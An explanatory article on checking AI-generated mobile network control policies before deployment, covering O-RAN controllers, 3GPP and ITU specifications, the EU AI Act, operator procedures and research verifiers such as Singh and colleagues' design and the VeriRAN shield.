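# Checking AI-Generated Network Control Policies Before Deployment

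## How learned policies control a mobile network

A network control policy is a rule or a proposed action that changes how a communication network runs. For example, an operator might move 30% of one cell's users to a neighboring cell, or put a lightly loaded cell to sleep overnight. Engineers long wrote these rules by hand, but researchers and equipment makers now train models to propose them. A model can propose something harmful, particularly when the network has changed since the model was trained. One safeguard is a verifier, a component separate from the model that checks each proposal against past records or a simulation and approves or refuses it before it takes effect. Current control workflows in radio networks lack this independent step, according to *Agentic AI for Ultra-Modern Networks* (Singh, Bhat and colleagues, 2025). Most experiments on the subject concern mobile radio networks,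 and nearly all run in simulators, emulators or small testbeds.

### Cells, load and interference

A mobile network divides its coverage area into cells. Each cell is the area a base station serves on one frequency band. Neighbouring cells overlap, so a phone near an edge can often connect to either. Moving its connection from one cell to the other is called a handover.

Every cell has a limited amount of radio spectrum. A scheduler in the base station divides it into small blocks of frequency and time, called physical resource blocks (PRBs), and shares them among the connected phones. PRB utilization, the share of blocks in use, is the usual measure of a cell's load. Neighbouring cells often transmit on the same frequencies, so one cell's signal interferes with phones in the next, especially when the cell is busy. The signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio (SINR) is the strength of the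 wanted signal relative to interference and noise combined, expressed in decibels. At 10 dB the signal is ten times as strong, at 20 dB a hundred times, and a loss of 3 dB halves the ratio. When SINR falls, the base station has to use a slower, more robust encoding, so the same video takes up more blocks. Throughput is the resulting data rate, usually given in megabits per second (Mbps). Operators track all of these as key performance indicators (KPIs); O-RAN documents use the term key performance measurement (KPM) for the measurements that base stations report.

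Singh and colleagues simulated two neighbouring cells, computing throughput as capacity times the share of PRBs still free times an efficiency factor. The congested cell had a capacity of 200 Mbps and a PRB utilization of 0.671, which left 0.329 free. Multiplying 200 by 0.329 gives about 66 Mbps, so the reported throughput of 59.9 Mbps implies an efficiency factor of roughly 0.91. After a policy moved some users to the neighbouring cell, utilization fell to 0.598, throughput rose to 72.4 Mbps and SINR improved by 1.14 dB. The formula is crude because it measures the cell's unused capacity, whereas a real cell with every PRB in use still carries a lot of traffic, with less for each user.

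The users who left the congested cell increased utilization and interference in the neighboring cell, so KPIs from one cell alone cannot show whether a change has helped the network.

### From the controllers to the base station

Traditional base stations were closed equipment with the vendor's control logic inside. O-RAN, an architecture specified by an industry body called the O-RAN Alliance, splits the base station into separate units with open interfaces between them and moves part of the control logic into two radio access network (RAN) intelligent controllers, or RICs. The two differ mainly in speed, and *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (Mayhoub, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of O-RAN data, gives the usual division. The near-real-time RIC hosts applications called xApps, whose control loops take between 10 ms and 1 s. The non-real-time RIC hosts rApps, which work on loops longer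 than a second and see more of the network and its history. For loops under 10 ms, researchers have proposed a third class of application that runs on the base station itself.

A decision reaches the radio over three interfaces. E2 carries measurements from the base station to the near-real-time RIC and control messages in the other direction. An xApp subscribes to the KPIs it needs, and the base station reports them at fixed intervals or when a trigger condition occurs. The xApp can use only the functions that the base station declares it supports when the connection is set up, as *xDevSM* (2026) describes. A1 carries guidance from the non-real-time RIC to the near-real-time RIC as structured text documents, which contain no radio commands but limit what the xApps may do. The operator's management system uses O1 to set configurations and to collect alarms, performance counters and records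 of past settings. Much of the historical data that an rApp learns from arrives through O1.

Even over E2, the controller leaves the execution of its decisions to the base station. In a handover, the xApp specifies the target cell, and the base station carries out the signalling with the phone (Lacava, Polese and colleagues, 2022, *Programmable and Customized Intelligence for Traffic Steering in 5G Networks*).

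"Policy" has several meanings in this field. On the A1 interface, it means one of the guidance documents. In reinforcement learning, it means the whole mapping from observed states to actions. "Network control policy" is a broader term that covers an A1 document, a single action by a learning agent, and a rewritten configuration.

### What the models produce

A policy generator is the component that proposes a network control policy. In the simplest kind, a model makes a forecast and a hand-written rule acts on it. Singh and colleagues trained a small neural network on ten-minute windows of KPIs to predict the next ten minutes. Whenever predicted PRB utilization went above 0.80, or the number of connected users passed a threshold, a rule chose a share of users between 0 and 50% to move to the neighbouring cell. A typical output would be "move 30% of cell A's users to cell B". Energy saving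 often works the same way. Mayhoub and colleagues describe an rApp that forecasts PRB utilization and user numbers and switches cells on and off accordingly. In this kind of generator, only the hand-written rule changes the network, and an engineer can read that rule.

Reinforcement learning merges the forecast and the rule. A learning agent takes actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and shifts towards the actions that earn more. Lacava and colleagues built an xApp of this kind. For each user at each step it has one possible output per cell, "hand this user over to cell *c*", plus the option of no handover. The reward is

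β · (log R_new − log R_old) − k

where R is the user's throughput before and after the step, β is a weight for that user and k is the cost of a handover. The logarithm gives the same credit for lifting a user from 1 to 2 Mbps as for lifting another from 10 to 20. The cost k is zero if the user stays put. Otherwise it equals K₀·e^(−δΔt), where Δt is the time since that user's last handover, so a second move soon after the first is expensive and the agent learns not to bounce people between cells. In simulations with up to 126 users and 8 base stations, the xApp improved throughput and spectral efficiency by 50% on average over conventional handover rules.

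That is a large gain, but the reward includes no limit that the agent must stay within. The agent receives PRB utilization as an input, and an overloaded cell lowers the reward by reducing its users' throughput, but the total can still be high when one cell is badly served.

*On AI Verification in Open RAN* (Soundrarajan, Fiandrino and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that controls network slices, the portions of a network that an operator sets aside for particular kinds of service. Every 250 ms, the agent sets the number of PRBs for each slice and chooses among three scheduling methods. Some systems combine approaches. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), a survey, includes one that uses a traffic forecast together with several learning agents to steer users between cells.

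Language models are the newest policy generators. They start from an intent, defined in a white paper on large models for telecoms as a high-level goal that leaves out the steps for reaching it (Mokh, De Domenico and colleagues, 2025). In an example from *The LLM as a Network Operator* (2025), a vision paper, the intent is to cut energy use downtown between midnight and 6 a.m., and a language model in an rApp would turn it into A1 directives.

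Triolo, Valcarenghi and Paolini (2026), in *An LLM-Driven Traffic-Control xApp for Dynamic 5G RAN Intents*, ran a working version on a testbed with a single emulated phone. The intent sets bounds on latency, packet loss and throughput. The model outputs a structured text file that lists traffic-control components in order, with their parameters. These determine which packets go into which queue, how long a packet may wait and how fast each queue may drain. When the researchers degraded the radio channel, link capacity dropped from about 24 to 11.5 Mbps, and the model's new configuration capped background traffic at about 11 Mbps. This shortened the queue in which a small, delay-sensitive stream had been losing packets.

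Speed is a problem for this third kind. The model, with 8 billion parameters, took 1.47 s on average to produce a policy, which exceeds the one-second bound of the near-real-time loop. The base station needed only 1.22 ms to install the policy. Triolo and colleagues keep the old configuration running while the model computes, so each new policy is based on a snapshot of the network about a second and a half old. *EvoRIC* (2026) instead uses a model small enough to run in under a second.

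### One decision on its way to the radio

Catalan-Cid, Aleixendri and colleagues (2026), in *ONDT*, ran a complete chain on an emulated network whose traffic follows an operator's records. Each site has coverage cells, which stay on, and a capacity cell, which can sleep when demand is low. The operator's requirement is 5 Mbps for each user, with a tolerated outage of 15%. A decision to switch a capacity cell off takes this path:

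1. The base stations report PRB utilization and throughput over E2 to an xApp, which writes them to a database.
2. An rApp reads the database. Its model infers from recent PRB utilization whether the capacity cell can sleep through the next control period without harm to service.
3. If the readings stay stable for a set time, the rApp writes an energy-saving policy and sends it over A1.
4. The xApp translates the policy into an E2 control message.
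5. The base station switches the cell off.

The rApp continues to monitor throughput and turns the cell back on once the outage exceeds the tolerance. The waiting time in the third step prevents the cell from switching on and off rapidly.

In this chain, the model only outputs a yes or no about one cell. Two pieces of ordinary software then turn that answer into a policy document and the document into a radio command. An error in either translation would do as much damage as an error in the model.

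The network also has to move a cell's users elsewhere before the cell goes to sleep. *Energy Saving and Traffic Steering Use Case and Testing* (2024) describes a test in which an rApp sends an A1 policy that marks the cell as forbidden, and an xApp then moves the users to other cells. When the cell is running again, the rApp asks for the policy to be deleted. The two applications may come from different vendors, but they have to work together for the cell to go to sleep safely.

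### A good model, a safe action, a completed action

An operator may want to know whether the model predicts well on test data, whether a particular action is safe now, and whether the base station carried out that action. These questions are easy to confuse.

Test accuracy is the most familiar of these and the easiest to report. *Traffic Load Prediction and Power Consumption Reduction for Multi-band Networks* (2023) used data from a commercial 4G network to forecast load and switch off unneeded frequency bands. Forecast accuracy was at most 88.42%, while the reported preservation of service quality was 93.72%. The two figures can differ because errors have unequal consequences. Forecasting too much load only wastes electricity by leaving an unneeded band on, while forecasting too little can leave users without capacity. Both figures are averages over past data, and neither is enough to determine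 whether a particular band can be switched off safely at a given time.

Whether to allow a policy's action depends on what the operator is prepared to accept and on the present state of the network, including anything that has happened since the test data ended, such as a fault in the neighbouring cell. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) separates predicting what an action will do from deciding whether to allow it, and the two remain separate even when the prediction is perfect. For example, a policy that will push the neighbour's PRB utilization to 0.80 would fail the 70% limit that Singh and colleagues give as an example in their design, but pass the 0.85 limit they use in their experiment. Their design therefore gives the two jobs to different components. One examines a trained model before it goes into service, and the other examines each policy the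 model produces.

Soundrarajan and colleagues note that the output of a forecaster or classifier needs further processing before it affects the network, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent's actions change the network directly. The changed network then supplies the agent's next input, so the effects of its decisions accumulate, and checking each decision separately is not enough to check the whole sequence.

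A well-formed action does not necessarily achieve its purpose. Triolo and colleagues tried three language models, and between 98.6% and 100% of the policies passed an automatic check of format, permitted components and parameter ranges. Yet the network met all the targets of the current intent only about 82% to 91% of the time, depending on the model. Some of the shortfall came from the changeover, because queues have to drain and senders adjust to a new rate before the KPIs settle.

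Feedback over the network's interfaces can show whether an action took place. When an xApp sends a control request over E2, the base station returns an acknowledgement if it processed the request and a failure message if it could not, though Mayhoub and colleagues point out that the sender can turn the acknowledgement off. *Open RAN xApps Design and Evaluation* (2023) notes that A1 also returns feedback on policies to the non-real-time RIC. An acknowledgement confirms that a request was processed but does not show how it affected users.

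Orders can also take effect after a delay. In the test network of *Maximising Energy Efficiency in Large-Scale Open RAN* (2025), switching a cell on took effect almost at once, but switching one off took 10 to 20 seconds. An operator who checked the KPIs five seconds after a switch-off order would find the cell still running, and could easily conclude from the normal readings that the order had done no harm.

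## What is checked today before a policy acts, and what is not

Operators can test a learned model before they put it into service. But in *Criticality-Based Guard Rail Validation for AI Agent Decisions in Autonomous Telecom Networks*, Sharma (2026), who works for the equipment maker Ericsson, reports that no mobile standard provides for checking each output once the model is running. An output might be an instruction to lower one cell's transmit power by 3 dB. Sharma found no standardised step for checking it before it is translated into an O1, A1 or E2 message, so the standards provide no way to stop a bad output from taking effect.

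In Sharma's main example, an energy-saving rApp correctly finds that a cell has no traffic and orders it to switch off, but the cell is the only one in its area that provides emergency service. A test of the model's accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because its load estimate was correct. The danger depends on what the neighbouring cells can take over, which the rApp's calculation does not include.

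Singh and colleagues make the broader claim that policies predicted by trained models often go directly into the network without robust verification. This claim about what operators do is much harder to check than Sharma's claim about what the standards contain. Singh and colleagues support it with a single reference and give no count of deployments.

In a traditional radio network, one vendor owns the controllers and the base stations and tests its own control actions internally. In O-RAN, an xApp from one company may send commands to base stations from several others, and its developers typically have no access to the network it will control. Zhang, Hossen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *OpenTwin* that no single party can certify an action end to end. On their testbed, a base station acknowledged changes it had never made. The operator seems best placed to check actions, since it has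 a contract with every supplier and receives measurements from all the equipment. But it usually cannot inspect the suppliers' code, so it would have to judge an action by its likely effects.

All three papers propose a remedy for the gap they describe, and none measures how often operators let unchecked policies through. A check missing from the standards may still exist in a product. Triolo and colleagues' xApp, for instance, already checked format and parameter ranges automatically. Sharma lists several patents and patent applications on related mechanisms. One, from Ericsson, restricts which learning agents may experiment on a cell according to how critical the cell is, but it does not examine their individual decisions. Another covers a system that changes how often an application acts, but only after performance has dropped and users have felt the effect. Patents show that companies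 are working on the problem, but not that any operator uses the result.

### Emulation and digital twins in the 3GPP specifications

3GPP, the partnership of standards bodies that specifies mobile networks, reserves "shall" for requirements, "should" for recommendations and "may" for permissions. This makes it fairly easy to tell whether a specification requires a check.

TS 28.105, the specification on managing machine learning, includes a step called AI/ML inference emulation. The October 2025 version, published in Europe by ETSI, defines this as running a model in an emulation environment to evaluate its performance before deploying it in the target environment. *AI/ML Management* (Al-Kanani and Yao, 2025), a presentation on 3GPP's work, places emulation between testing and deployment. Testing shows how well the model predicts on data not used in training. Emulation then runs it in an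 environment that resembles the network where it will work.

A draft 3GPP revision of the relevant clause leaves operators free to skip emulation. It says that a user of the management system "may wish to receive" information from emulation, and that the system "should" be able to support this. The draft also notes that emulation environments differ in how closely they reproduce expected conditions, so a good result is stronger evidence in some than in others.

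Emulation evaluates the model as a whole, and an operator can only emulate conditions that someone has thought of. A good emulation result, like high test accuracy, is weak evidence that a particular action is safe once the network has changed.

For a model already in service, 3GPP provides a performance report and an off switch. The report includes a confidence score for the model's decisions, but Sharma points out that this score measures the model's performance and cannot block a decision. In the emergency example, the rApp could report full confidence that the cell was empty, and the report would be correct. The off switch deactivates the whole inference function, so an operator cannot stop one bad decision without also stopping all the good ones. Sharma worked from a 2026 version of TS 28.105, which suggests that revisions since October 2025 have not added a check on single decisions.

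3GPP also treats the algorithm inside a model as proprietary and outside the scope of standardisation. A standardised check would therefore have to use the model's inputs and outputs.

Another specification, TS 28.561, comes closer to such a check. In this document, published by ETSI as *5G; Management and orchestration; Management aspects of Network Digital Twins* (2026), 3GPP defines a network digital twin as a virtual replica of all or part of a mobile network and specifies it as a service that other software can call. An automation function describes a network scenario and a configuration to evaluate. The twin simulates them and reports predicted values for KPIs such as throughput. If the results fall short of the operator's requirements, the function can change the configuration and try again.

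One intended use is evaluating high-risk operations, which 3GPP defines as those that could have a major impact on service, such as invalid configurations, policy changes and software upgrades. Besides single proposed changes like these, the specification covers the settings of an automation function, which may make many changes. For an energy-saving function, an operator could simulate which cells the function groups together and how far they overlap, and see how its decisions would affect energy efficiency and users' throughput.

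Sharma's comparison of existing approaches does not include TS 28.561, and the claim that the standards have no such step needs qualifying. The standards offer a way to evaluate a particular action before it takes effect, but they do not require anyone to use it. The requirements for automation and verification are all that the management system "should" support or have a capability. A vendor can build the twin without making its automation functions consult it, and a function that receives a bad report can still go ahead. The twin cannot stop it, because 3GPP confines the twin to supporting decisions and gives it no control over the live network.

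The specification leaves open two other matters that affect how far a favourable report can be trusted. The twin may sit outside or inside the automation function, and if it is inside, one supplier could write both the proposal and the test. The required accuracy also isn't fixed, since 3GPP expects a twin to be a good approximation of the real network but lets the user request a precision and a maximum run time.

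Zhang, Hossen and colleagues note that one simulation run takes minutes, while an xApp has to decide within a second at most. A twin that starts a new simulation for every request could check an rApp's plan for the night but would be far too slow to check individual handovers.

3GPP is still extending the specification. Its draft study (3GPP, 2026) collects use cases and possible requirements for how digital twins and automation functions interact, and will end with recommendations for further standards work. Researchers already include the check in their accounts of how a twin should operate. *Tutorial on Closed-Loop and Application-Aware Digital Twins for Future Wireless Networks* (Liu, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) describes a six-stage cycle, drawn from recent literature, in which candidate decisions are evaluated just before the network applies the authorised ones.

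### O-RAN and ITU documents

The O-RAN Alliance is firmer than 3GPP about testing models. The 2021 edition of its AI/ML workflow description calls for developers to train and test a model before deployment, and rules out putting a completely untrained model into the network. This applies even to reinforcement learning, where an agent could in principle learn everything by trial and error on live users. But this is again a check on the model, and it does not limit what policies the model can propose once it has passed.

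According to Sharma, the alliance's specifications include a way to detect conflicting parameter changes. This would catch one rApp raising a cell's power while another lowered it, but not a single rApp switching off the emergency cell, because there would be no conflicting request to keep that cell on.

The alliance's security group has also considered attacks on the same path. It rates manipulating a model's output to force a wrong decision as a high-impact attack, and it recommends monitoring as a control. Sharma objects that the group does not specify how to judge whether an output is safe or what to do with an unsafe one. Without those specifications, monitoring could record damage without preventing it.

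The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, covers digital twins in Recommendation Y.3092, *Digital twin for management and orchestration in IMT-2020 networks and beyond* (2024). The recommendation groups its requirements under general requirements, data security, data collection and data generation. These headings concern the twin itself, the tool that a verifier might consult, and none is devoted to approving network actions. ITU recommendations are voluntary unless a country writes them into law.

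### Whether the EU AI Act applies

A legal duty could apply more broadly than a standard. Sharma argues that AI managing telecommunications infrastructure is "likely high-risk" under the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation whose obligations depend on the risk a system poses. The Act's text makes this classification less certain than Sharma's wording implies.

Annex III of the Act lists, among other high-risk uses, AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. Public communications networks belong to that infrastructure, so whether this entry covers a network control model depends on what "safety component" means. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, describe safety components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure, or people's health and safety and their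 property, but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. Their examples are systems for monitoring water pressure and fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres. A model that balances load between cells or saves electricity does not resemble either of these, because its purpose is to make the network run better.

However, one argument for Sharma's view is that the Act's general definition of a safety component also includes a component whose failure endangers health or safety. An rApp that can remove an area's only emergency coverage arguably fits this definition, while one that can only adjust video traffic does not. On this reading, the classification would depend on what the operator allows a model to change, so no single answer would be right for all network AI. Oddly, a verifier that uses a learned model to protect emergency coverage would then match the recitals'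 description better than most of the policy generators it would check.

If a system is high-risk, its provider has to manage risks, keep logs and ensure that the system is accurate and robust. Article 14 adds human oversight, which means that the people in charge must be able to interpret the system's output, disregard or override it, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. Sharma proposes to meet part of this by blocking unsafe decisions automatically. That would be useful, but it would probably not satisfy the article on its own, because the article concerns oversight by people. Being able to override an output is also different from having to approve each action beforehand, so an operator could comply and still let a model's decisions take effect unexamined, provided that staff could step in.

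None of these duties applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has moved the starting date for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Operators' own procedures

For now, much depends on how operators approve changes internally. The US operator AT&T required a second person to review the configuration of new equipment, but in the early hours of 22 February 2024 an employee connected a misconfigured network element that nobody had reviewed. The network responded to the error by disconnecting all of its users' devices. The outage affected more than 125 million devices and blocked over 92 million voice calls and more than 25,000 calls to the emergency number 911. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, found in its July 2024 report on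 the outage that AT&T had also tested the change inadequately.

No learned policy was involved. A person made the change, and other people failed to check it even though the company already had a suitable procedure.

AT&T reversed the change in about two hours, but service took at least twelve hours to return fully because the devices all tried to register again and overwhelmed the registration systems. Undoing a bad action does not necessarily undo its effects, so rollback cannot fully replace checking first. 3GPP calls this kind of registration surge a signalling storm. Its TS 28.561 lists recovery from a network interruption among the cases an operator could simulate in advance, with a multiplier to adjust the surge's severity.

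According to the FCC, AT&T has since adopted procedures under which maintenance work cannot go ahead without confirmation that the required reviews have taken place. AT&T already had reviews, but work did not have to wait for them. A digital twin that an automation function may consult is like the old rule, and a verifier whose approval the function needs before acting is like the new one.

Equipment makers describe similar controls around AI. In *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Nokia Bell Labs, review how language models help run networks. They report that the models interpret requests, gather evidence and draft configuration changes, while execution stays with controllers, verifiers, authorisation mechanisms and change-management systems. This is somewhat reassuring about language models,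 and it is in tension with Singh and colleagues' claim that unverified deployment is common. However, the evidence comes from published systems and industry prototypes, partly through a vendor, and cannot replace an audit of operators. It is also less reassuring about reinforcement learning, where the agent is itself the controller.

The same review distinguishes outputs that are only advice, outputs that need a person's approval, and outputs that a system may execute automatically within an authorised scope. The gap in the standards is most serious for automatic execution, which operators are moving towards. TM Forum, an industry association, grades network autonomy from level 0 to level 5. Sharma describes the step from level 3 to level 4 as the point where autonomous action within guard rails replaces human approval.

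Operators cannot simply extend human review to models at level 4. AT&T's rule was made for changes that engineers carry out one at a time in a maintenance window. The slicing agent that Soundrarajan and colleagues studied acts every 250 ms, or 345,600 times a day. Engineers could approve the agent once or limit what it may do, but only fast software could check each decision.

Research systems have begun to do this. Zhang, Hossen and colleagues mention SafetyCopilot, which screens actions in the near-real-time RIC against handwritten safety rules. They also compared five earlier platforms for building digital twins of O-RAN networks. Four supported some testing of control policies before deployment, but none screened each action as it arose.

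## A verifier between the policy generator and the network

Singh and colleagues, most of whom work at Samsung, published their design at the IEEE International Conference on Communications. It requires a separate verifier to approve each network control policy before it takes effect. The policy generator proposes an action and forecasts its effects. The verifier compares that forecast with a reference prediction and decides whether to approve the action. If it does, another component can change the network.

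The full design has thirteen components, which Singh and colleagues call agents. Each is a program that does one job and exchanges structured messages with the others. Some contain learned models, while others only clean data or write logs.

### From forecast to deployment

A falling KPI, an alarm or a schedule starts the process. One agent collects PRB utilization, SINR, throughput and user counts from the congested cell and its neighbours, and another cleans the readings and groups them into fixed time windows. The components below handle the decision.

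| Component | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor | A validated model and recent KPIs | Forecast KPIs with confidence intervals |
| Policy generator | Forecast KPIs | Proposed policies with their expected effects |
| Simulator/baseline agent | Historical KPIs and simulation settings | Reference KPIs for safe or expected behaviour |
| Verifier | Proposed policy, forecast KPIs and reference KPIs | Approved, rejected or retraining required |
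| Deployment agent | Approved policy | New settings on the base station |
| Drift detector | Live KPIs, forecast errors and the verifier's feedback | Drift alerts and retraining requests |

Suppose the predictor forecasts that cell A's PRB utilization will soon reach 0.85. The policy generator might propose moving 30% of A's users to cell B and predict that this will lower A's utilization to 0.60. The simulator/baseline agent separately estimates the move's effect on both cells, so the verifier has two predictions of what the move would do.

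The reference can be historical or simulated. A historical baseline reconstructs how the cells normally behave, so it is the same whether the policy moves 10% of the users or 50%. It can show that a forecast looks abnormal, but estimating a new policy's effect from old records requires further methods. A simulated reference, which Singh and colleagues used in their experiment, depends on the proposed policy.

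The verifier measures how far the forecast deviates from the reference and checks the KPIs against the operator's limits. A policy can pass one test and fail the other. If the forecast puts cell B at 0.40 and the reference puts it at 0.60, at least one of them is wrong, but the policy may still be harmless because both values are below a limit of 0.70. If both put cell B at 0.75, they agree, but the policy fails because the value is over the limit. Singh and colleagues do not specify how large a deviation the verifier tolerates, or what it does when a policy fails only one test.

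After an approval, the deployment agent translates the policy into commands for the equipment, applies them and records the time. It keeps the earlier settings so it can restore them if KPIs get worse. After a rejection, the policy is not deployed and the verifier notifies the drift detector.

Singh and colleagues describe the third verdict, retraining, in two ways. In their list of components, it is a label the verifier gives to a policy, but in their account of the workflow, the verifier rejects the policy and the drift detector then determines whether the model is out of date and should be retrained. The second arrangement seems more workable, because one bad policy is little evidence about a model and the drift detector has a record of past forecast errors. The detector uses two standard statistical tests. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions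 of two sets of readings, such as this week's and last month's. CUSUM adds up deviations from an expected value, so a small shift that persists eventually pushes the total past a threshold.

The workflow has no step in which the policy generator proposes a milder version of a rejected policy. The generator can propose moving any share of users up to 50%, so a verifier that rejects moving 40% might well have accepted 10%.

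### The two-cell experiment

Singh and colleagues tested the design on traffic steering between two cells. They describe testbeds based on ns-3, a packet-level network simulator, and OpenAirInterface, an open-source 5G software stack, but they calculate KPIs from the load using fixed formulas. Cell A has a nominal capacity of 200 Mbps and starts with 120 of the 200 users. Cell B has a nominal capacity of 150 Mbps and starts with the other 80. The run lasts 240 simulated minutes, and users don't move during it. Between minutes 100 and 140, up to 90 more users join cell A.

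At minute 138, just before a policy was likely to take effect, the researchers degraded cell B to imitate a partial outage or maintenance work. They added 0.15 to its baseline PRB utilization, cut its capacity to 60% of the original (90 Mbps) and lowered its SINR by about 2 dB. The predictor's training data came from before the surge and contained nothing similar.

They then compared two ways of handling the resulting policy. In one, it went directly into the network. In the other, the simulator/baseline agent first simulated its effects from current telemetry, including the degraded state of cell B. The verifier then checked the simulated results for the neighbour against safety limits, such as PRB utilization below 0.85, and blocked the policy. The evaluation covers minutes 140 to 169.

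| KPI | Before deployment | After direct deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Cell A, connected users | 175.1 | 157.1 |
| Cell A, throughput | 59.9 Mbps | 72.4 Mbps |
| Cell A, PRB utilization | 0.671 | 0.598 |
| Cell A, SINR | – | 1.14 dB higher |
| Cell B, PRB utilization | 0.413 | 0.586 |

Singh and colleagues also report that cell B's throughput collapsed and its SINR degraded severely under direct deployment, but give no figures for either. With the verifier, cell B received no extra users and cell A stayed congested.

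The retraining verdict does not appear in the results, and retraining could hardly have helped. The simulator produced one reading a minute, so two minutes after the fault there were only two or three examples of the new conditions to learn from. In a sudden fault, refusing a policy protects the network immediately, while retraining can only improve later decisions.

### How far the result supports the design

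The experiment has one proposal, which the verifier refused, so it only compares acting with doing nothing. A verifier that refused every proposal would have produced the same results. Repeating the run would add nothing, because the simulator is deterministic. Distinguishing the tested verifier from one that always refuses would take further runs in which the policy is safe, and a count of false refusals. Zhang, Hossen and colleagues counted false refusals for OpenTwin, using an oracle with the true outcome of every action. At its most permissive setting, their gate let through only 47% of the safe actions.

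It is also unclear which limit the policy broke. Under direct deployment, the 95th percentile of cell B's PRB utilization was 0.663, below both the 0.70 limit in the design and the 0.85 limit in the experiment. With one reading a minute for half an hour, only one or two readings could have been higher. The policy might instead have broken the SINR limit, which the design mentions without giving a number. Or the reference might have predicted a higher load than actually followed, which would make this a false refusal. Singh and colleagues do not report the predicted values, which would show what happened.

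Direct deployment balanced the load well, leaving the two cells at 0.598 and 0.586. Any serious harm must therefore be in cell B's throughput and SINR.

The policy's share of that harm depends on whether cell B's starting utilization of 0.413 already includes the 0.15 that the fault alone added, which Singh and colleagues do not state. The simulator's throughput formula gives a rough estimate for each case, assuming that cell B has a capacity of 90 Mbps and the same efficiency factor as cell A, about 0.91.

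| | If 0.413 includes the fault | If 0.413 excludes the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Cell B's utilization without the policy | 0.413 | 0.563 |
| Cell B's utilization with the policy | 0.586 | 0.586 |
| Increase due to the policy | 0.173 | 0.023 |
| Cell B's throughput loss due to the policy | about 14 Mbps | about 2 Mbps |
| Cell A's throughput gain | 12.5 Mbps | 12.5 Mbps |

If 0.413 includes the fault, cell B lost slightly more under the policy than cell A gained, and refusing the policy was reasonable. If not, refusing it gave up more than 10 Mbps across the two cells to keep cell B from losing 2 Mbps. Cell A's figures are weak evidence that 0.413 does include the fault. Losing 18 users lowered cell A's utilization by 0.073, and the same traffic would fill about 0.16 of a 90 Mbps cell, close to cell B's increase of 0.173. But this comparison holds only if the simulator scales load by capacity,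 which Singh and colleagues do not specify.

The paper concludes from the experiment that operators must always pair predictive models with independent verification, but the verifier also had fresher information than the predictor. Its reference started from telemetry that already showed the fault, while the predictor relied on patterns from before the surge. The policy generator might have withdrawn the policy without any verifier if it had checked cell B's current state against the same limit, and an independent verifier with last month's baseline might have approved it.

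Separating the two explanations would take at least two more runs, one with a self-checking generator that has current data and one with an independent verifier that has old data. An independent verifier could still catch errors that a generator would repeat when checking itself, but this experiment does not isolate that benefit. Singh and colleagues also do not say whether the reference used the same formulas as the simulated network. If it did, its predictions could hardly be wrong, which is an advantage no operator has.

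*FAROS* (Eftekhari, Mortazavi and colleagues, 2026) reports some comparisons of the kind missing here. Its learned agents control network slices by raising or lowering resources by 10%, switching the scheduling method, or leaving the settings unchanged. *FAROS* tests ten trained versions from 500 matched starting points each, and logs both the proposed and the executed action for 150,000 decisions. Adding a rule-based filter to the same learned agent cut the rate of actions that the rules prohibit in risky states from 6.67% to zero.

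A more elaborate checker, which also estimates the next-step effect of each permitted action, changed 22.61% of the proposals. Service recovered within ten steps in 90.56% of cases with this checker, against 80.87% with the simpler filter. Eftekhari and colleagues also tried a fixed rule with no learning, and service recovered in 97.57% of cases. Here an operator would have done better to drop the learned agent than to check it. The elaborate checker also scored actions with the same network model that the researchers used for the evaluation, an advantage that Singh and colleagues' reference may also have had. That model's coefficients are assumptions, not radio measurements.

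### VeriRAN's rule-based shield

A verifier can also work without predicting outcomes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* defines shielding as placing a filter around a learned policy to block or replace actions that violate a stated property. *VeriRAN* (Basaran and Dressler, 2026), a three-page conference poster from TU Berlin, applies this idea to the near-real-time RIC. Its shield is in the control path, so every action must pass through it before reaching the base station.

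The action is a division of radio capacity among three slices, which carry ordinary broadband, delay-critical traffic and AI services. Two agents each propose a division every second. One responds to radio conditions and the other to service measurements such as latency and packet loss. Basaran and Dressler describe both as controllers that react to current measurements and mention no training for either, so the experiment says little about learned policy generators in particular. A fixed formula then combines the proposals:

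a = λ · a_radio + (1 − λ) · a_service

The weight λ is 0.45 in normal conditions and 0.52 when the radio signal is poor, which gives the radio agent slightly more influence.

The shield tests the combined action in three ways:

- **Minimum shares.** Broadband must receive at least 20% of capacity, delay-critical traffic 25% and AI services 10%. The minimum for delay-critical traffic rises to 40% under stress, for example when demand is high or the measurements look unusual. The shield raises any share that is too low.
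- **Size of the change.** No share may change by more than 20 percentage points from one second to the next. The shield trims larger changes.
- **Quality of the data.** If measurements are stale, very unlike the expected data or marked as a possible attack, the shield discards the proposal. It does the same when a very weak signal coincides with heavy load.

The replacement is a weighted average, with 45% of the weight on the previous division and 55% on a preset safe division of 28%, 55% and 17%. If the slices previously had 50%, 30% and 20%, the fallback gives them about 38%, 44% and 18%. Delay-critical traffic gets a much larger share, but the other services keep running. If delay-critical traffic previously had at least the required 25%, the fallback gives it more than 41%, which also satisfies the stricter minimum.

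These tests all check the proposed action and the data behind it. The shield does not estimate the latency users will experience, and a 40% share may be too small in a large enough surge. It also has no rule about neighbouring cells, so in Singh and colleagues' experiment it could have reacted to the fault in cell B only if the fault had made the measurements look abnormal. Its advantage is that comparing a few numbers with fixed limits takes almost no time.

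Basaran and Dressler replayed the same dataset to four controllers. The dataset covers steady traffic, bursts of delay-critical demand, a change in the radio channel and corrupted measurements. The 99th-percentile latency and the violations in this table are for delay-critical traffic.

| Controller | Throughput (Mbps) | 99th-percentile latency (ms) | Service violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares | 132.25 | 5.34 | 2.05% |
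| One agent | 133.77 | 77.69 | 7.30% |
| Two agents, no shield | 132.75 | 3.43 | 1.66% |
| Two agents with shield (VeriRAN) | 130.32 | 2.43 | 0.40% |

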